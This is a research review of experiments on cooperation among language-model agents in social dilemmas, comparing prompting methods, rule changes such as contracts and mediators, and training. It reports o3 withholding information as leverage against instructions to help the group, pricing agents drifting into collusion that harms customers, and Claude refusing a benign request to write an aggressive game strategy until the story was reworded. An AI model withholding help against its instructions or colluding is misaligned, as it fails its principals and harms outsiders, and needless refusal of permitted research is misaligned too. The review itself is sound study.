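In a GovSim experiment by Piatti and colleagues, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a sustainable pattern of fishing before a fifth joined. The newcomer knew nothing of what had happened before and was told to maximize its own profit regardless of the others. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 tons to 35. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it.

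The newcomer was selfish and also didn't know the local custom, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from each. Testing a newcomer with the same goals as the rest would show whether not knowing the custom is enough to upset it. SCoT might help such a newcomer, because it could predict the others' catches from a month or two of history and fit in. It would not restrain a newcomer that wanted as many fish as possible in the current month.

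Fixed games with known payoffs also do not show how agents would do in less structured situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) addresses this through a contest built on Concordia, software that simulates social situations in ordinary language. Such tests matter for SCoT because Akata and colleagues developed it on a single game.

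### Matching actions or private sacrifice

The results of these experiments appear to conflict on whether thinking about others helps a group, in large part because the tasks required different things. Riedl's agents had to choose actions that fit together, and no agent lost anything by adjusting its number. In a single round of a public goods game, the actions don't need to fit together. The group does best if everyone contributes, and the only obstacle is that each player would rather not contribute.

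GovSim requires both. An agent has to leave fish in the lake that it could have caught, and the five agents have to agree on how much each may take. A prompt containing a specific, equal limit worked well there, perhaps because it gave the agents a common plan as well as a reason to hold back.

The distinction doesn't explain every result. The long repeated games of Liu and colleagues have cooperative equilibria, so agents need to coordinate on cooperating and not just be willing to accept a personal loss. Yet more history and more reasoning often reduced cooperation. The agents had to recover from past defections, and predicting the next move from the record gave them no way to do that.

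A small rule change can make forecasts essential in a public goods game. Suppose the three players again have 1 point each, but each receives 1.5 points from the pool if at least two contribute, and nothing otherwise. A player who expects exactly one of the others to contribute should contribute too, and end with 1.5 points instead of 1. If it expects neither to contribute, contributing would waste its point. If it expects both to, it can keep its point and end with 2.5 instead of 1.5. Contributing is worthwhile only if the player is at least two-thirds sure that exactly one of the others will contribute.

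SCoT could raise contributions in this game by leading a player to predict that the group needs its point, but it could equally lower them by leading the player to predict that the other two will contribute. The group gets the reward in three equilibria, each with a different player keeping its point, and every player would prefer to be the one that keeps it. As in the Battle of the Sexes, identical copies of a model would need something to distinguish them before a forecast could help them.

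## Prompts compared with changed rules and with training

In the last example, changing how the pool paid out made a previously irrelevant forecast useful. SCoT can't have this effect because it doesn't change the payoffs. The designer of the setting where agents meet can change what each agent gains by cooperating, and a developer can train a model to play differently under any prompt. The owner of a single agent usually can't do either and may be able to change only its prompt.

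### Four changes to the rules

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four rule changes in four social dilemmas. Two are the Prisoner's Dilemma and the three-player public goods game from the previous section. In its Traveler's Dilemma, two players name prices from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Naming $4 against a rival's $5 earns $6, whereas matching the rival earns $5, and similar reasoning drives both prices down to $2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

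The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination three times and told each model to maximize its own points.

In single rounds under the ordinary rules, the newer models nearly always defected, with or without built-in reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated more often, about half the time, and it contributed in only about 20% of public goods games. In Li and Shirado's experiment, by contrast, GPT-4o nearly always contributed when asked directly. The instruction to maximize its own points and the request for written reasoning probably explain much of the difference. The low cooperation rates therefore show how recent models play when told to be selfish, which suits a test of rules meant to work on selfish players.

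Under repetition, the same players stayed together, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. Of the other two changes, one added a mediator that could move on a player's behalf, and the other added contracts that made players pay each other depending on their moves.

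The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 100 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
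| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four rule changes can make full cooperation an equilibrium, although universal defection is still an equilibrium too. The differences in the table therefore depend on how well the models used each set of rules.

#### How mediators and contracts change the best response

One possible mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Both players know this in advance. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the first section, a player whose partner delegates earns 8 points by delegating too. If the player defects instead, the mediator defects for the partner and the player earns only 5. If the partner does not delegate, the mediator defects for the player, so delegating earns the same as defecting. A selfish player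 therefore loses nothing by delegating and may gain 3 points.

A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator t points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 10 − t points, compared with 8 for cooperating, so cooperating is the best response to cooperation when t is above 2. Cooperating with a defector earns t points, compared with 5 for defecting, so when t is above 5, cooperating is best whatever the partner does. The contract only moves points between the players, a property that Hao and colleagues call budget balance, and no points move if both cooperate.

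SCoT could work well under either rule. A player that predicts its partner will delegate has a reason to delegate in the current round, even without thinking about later ones. Under a contract, the prediction matters only if the payment is between 2 and 5 points. At 3 points, for example, a player should cooperate only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its partner will.

The models had to invent these arrangements themselves. Each proposed a mediator or contract, then they all voted and played under the winning proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, no matter what the others did. A group often needed only one good proposal. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator even when it was in their interest, which helps explain why mediators did worse than contracts.

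Contracts can also leave a player worse off. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. These averages varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues remark that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts.

#### Why changing partners hurt cooperation

When two players keep meeting, either can deter the other from defecting again by retaliating. When partners change, strangers must do the punishing and judge from the record whether an earlier defection was greedy or deserved. A player that punishes a defector can look like a defector to its next partner, unless that partner also sees who it was punishing.

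The fuller records contained this information, but the models cooperated less when they had it. They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet, so cooperating did little to earn a player cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. In the reputation setting, they expressed concern about the other players' intentions in 58% of their explanations and did not mention reciprocity.

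In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation worked better when the models saw fewer past rounds, which fits the "memory curse" that Liu and colleagues found. It also worked better when another round was less likely, although in theory a higher continuation value should make reputation more effective. The models evidently were not following the strategy that makes reputation work in theory.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. Average payoffs rose to at least 99 on the scale above under repetition, mediators and contracts. They fell from 7 to 2 under the ordinary rules, as less cooperative models displaced GPT-4o. But users could only choose among six fixed models and couldn't rewrite the prompts to exploit the new rules.

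#### Simpler rules for coordination

The ranking changed in the Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best by choosing the same risky option and neither gains by switching alone. Average scores, out of 5, were 3.67 under the ordinary rules, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediators, 4.79 with repetition and at least 4.89 with either form of reputation. Contracts, which worked best in the dilemmas, helped least here, perhaps because they complicated a game that only required the players to trust each other.

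The Battle of the Sexes needs even less, only a coin toss that both players can see. If both know that heads means Football and tails means Ballet, following the coin is each player's best response to the other following it. They match every time and average 8.5 points each. Tewolde and colleagues left out shared recommendations like this because such recommendations can't resolve a social dilemma, where defecting would still be best. In a coordination problem, though, they can get the players to match, which SCoT can't guarantee even for identical copies of a model.

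### When helping costs nothing

A model may fail to help because it lacks the ability, or it may be able to help and still not do so. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to separate these causes with a game in which agents lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed which agents held each piece. Agents could request and send pieces without penalty, and senders kept their own copies. The prompt told every agent to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue.

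A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting each task as soon as possible. To find out why the models completed fewer, the researchers automated either the requests or the answers. They then restored the normal game and tried two remedies. One was an instruction that spelled out the program's three steps. The other was a bonus for each piece an agent sent, worth a tenth of the revenue from a task. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the program's total.

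| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated | With instruction | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
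| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

o3 is the clearest case of a model that could do the work but held back help. It completed 95% of the possible tasks when the program answered requests for it, and only 15% when it had to answer automated requests itself. In 39% of its private notes, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one item "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It did well when the program made its requests but poorly when it had to make them itself.

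Yadav and colleagues also classify o3-mini and GPT-5-mini as mainly unwilling to cooperate. This is doubtful for o3-mini, which answered about 95% of requests in the normal game and hardly ever wrote about withholding. Its output fell by two-thirds when the program took over its requests, even though that should have made its job easier. It also submitted a smaller share of the tasks it could complete. The automated requests may have overwhelmed it, in which case this condition measured more than willingness to help.

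They conclude that instructions help models that lack competence, while small incentives help models that won't cooperate. The results fit this conclusion only loosely. Of the three models they class as unwilling, only o3 gained more from the bonus than from the instruction. The instruction also told agents to send what others requested, so it addressed unwillingness as well as confusion. Even with the bonus, o3 reached less than half of the possible total.

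A forecast has no obvious use in this game because sending information is the right move whatever the other agents do. A model that already treats information as something to trade might even use a forecast to bargain harder. A direct instruction seems better when the helpful action is known in advance, and SCoT seems better when the helpful action depends on what another agent will do.

### Owners who write selfish prompts

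The agents in that experiment all received the same instructions from one team. When different people own the agents, each owner decides what to ask for. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, studied this choice by asking GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for a 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-4o then turned each written strategy into a program. In each round, both players earned 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned nothing.

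These are the average points per round for the owner choosing the row, using GPT-4o's strategies from the basic prompt.

| Owner's prompt | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |

In this experiment, an owner did better with an aggressive prompt only when the other owner's agent was also aggressive. Choosing a prompt was therefore a coordination problem, although the agents were playing a social dilemma. A cooperative prompt earned more if there was at least a 22% chance that the other owner had also chosen one. But an aggressive agent earned more than its cooperative opponent, 2.09 points to 1.55, which might appeal to a firm that mainly wants to beat a rival.

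The incentive to be aggressive disappeared for GPT-4o when the prompt asked it to criticize and revise its strategy, or described the game as a realistic situation such as a trade negotiation. It also disappeared when one move in ten went wrong by accident. These results depend on how well the models retaliate. Aggressive prompts do badly because cooperative strategies usually behave like tit-for-tat. An owner facing a partner that always gives way would have more reason to choose an aggressive prompt.

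GPT-4's games with stubborn partners showed that SCoT has this weakness. Hao and colleagues' LLM-Nash framework treats the prompt as a player's strategy. Its equilibria can differ from those of the original game, so researchers who test one prompt at a time may miss what happens when agents' owners choose prompts in response to each other.

It is unclear whether selfish prompts would spread. Willis and colleagues simulated groups of 12 in which copies of successful agents replaced others. Starting from equal numbers, aggressive agents took over in 13% to 19% of the GPT-4o runs without accidental moves, compared with the 33% expected if they had no disadvantage. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that cooperative agents keep their advantage with newer models in groups of 12. But *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*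 (2026) found that large groups tended towards poor outcomes when users copied successful set-ups. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in games about shared resources and public goods. The studies differ in their games, their group sizes and how strategies spread, so we can't say which difference matters. One possible reason for the poor outcomes in large groups is that withholding a contribution punishes everyone, whereas retaliation in a pair falls on the player who defected.

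### Wording and cost

Rewording a prompt can change play as much as changing its purpose. In Willis and colleagues' games with accidental moves, two cooperative Claude strategies averaged 2.07 points a round under the basic prompt and 2.51 when the prompt described a realistic situation. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy when the story was about academics hiding findings from colleagues. The researchers solved the refusals by replacing the academics with commercial engineers who faced similar choices and payoffs.

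For GPT-4o, asking for self-criticism raised the payoff of two aggressive strategies from 1.81 to 2.20 because they cooperated more, but it also meant that an owner lost less by choosing aggression. An improvement measured between two agents with one wording may therefore not hold for other partners or wordings. Kang cites several repeated-game experiments, including those by Akata and colleagues and by Willis and colleagues, as evidence that small changes to the prompt or procedure can disrupt cooperation. Tests of SCoT should at least vary the phrasing of both questions, the order of the options and the story around the game.

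SCoT also takes longer than the base prompt. The second call includes the answer to the first, so the two can't run at the same time. Both calls repeat the rules and history, which roughly doubles the text the model has to process. In a group, the model may also have to predict what several players will do. A reasoning model might still use more computation in one call than an ordinary model uses in two. Contracts add steps too, since each agent in CoopEval had to propose one, vote, decide whether to accept the winner and then play.

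### Prompts or training

An owner can use SCoT immediately, even with a model whose internal workings it can't change, because a prompt requires no new training and no agreement from other developers. Kang considers it impractical to require every competing developer to give its agents the same extra training. A contract needs someone to enforce it and payoffs that players can transfer to each other, and a mediator has to be trustworthy. The case for SCoT is strongest where an agent gains by adapting even if its partner doesn't, as GPT-4 did against stubborn partners.

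Training could make a useful habit last without a prompt in every round. Hao and colleagues describe MARSHAL, a 2025 training method in which models play cooperative and competitive games with copies of themselves. The training improved the models' strategic ability and their results on other multi-agent tests. These gains are encouraging for coordination, which requires skill in adapting to others, but they don't show that the models became more willing to give up their own points.

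*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trains for willingness more directly. It fine-tunes models (trains them further on chosen examples) towards either rational or moral preferences, then has pairs of them set prices as competing firms. In one condition, the prompt stresses long-run profit, which usually leads such agents to set high prices. The experiment therefore tests whether a trained preference still guides a model's behaviour when its owner's prompt encourages the opposite, which is a harder test than a neutral game.

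Training can make models more or less cooperative. Willis and colleagues suspect that training on human values made their models cooperative even when prompted to be neutral. Training for reasoning may have had the opposite effect on other models. Tewolde and colleagues point out that programs rewarded for their own success in single-round dilemmas tend to learn to defect. A developer who wants cooperative agents has to choose training partners and rewards carefully, and keep doing so while rivals train their agents to win.

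### When coordination harms outsiders

The payoffs in these games leave out everyone who isn't playing. Suppose that cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma means charging a high price, and defecting means undercutting the other firm. Two firms that both charge high prices earn 16 points together instead of 10. If those prices cost their customers 9 points, the firms gain 6 points but society as a whole loses 3.

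*Institutional AI* (2026) notes that firms already use automated pricing widely on major platforms. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), Q-learning programs could reach supracompetitive prices (prices above the competitive level) without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, asked whether language-model agents would do the same without being told to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish and colleagues claim to be the first to study this experimentally. Kang cites them among researchers who found collusive or supracompetitive outcomes, which also depended on the wording of the prompts and on whether the agents could communicate.

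A firm might arrive at a collusive prompt just by looking for a profitable one. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), one language model rewrote the pricing agents' general instructions after each simulated market. This produced steadier markets and collusion that carried over to new settings. A firm using this method might never intend to collude or read an instruction to do so.

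Firms can also avoid competing by dividing a market. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products and chose how much of each to produce. The firms had persistent memory and came to specialize in different products without communicating directly.

SCoT might have opposite effects on these two kinds of collusion. A firm that predicts a high price from its rival can usually earn more in that round by undercutting it, so SCoT should make high prices harder to sustain. A method like PS-BR, which considers how the rival will respond later, could help sustain them. Market division is different because if a firm predicts that its rival will concentrate on one product, its best response may well be to concentrate on another. Dividing the market is then a coordination problem, which SCoT could make easier. These predictions follow from the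 theory and still need testing with pricing agents.

The same concern applies to the rules that worked best in *CoopEval*. A contract that makes the firm with the lower price compensate the other would enforce a price-fixing agreement, and a mediator that sets both firms' prices would be running a cartel. For this reason, Tewolde and colleagues advise caution in applying their results.
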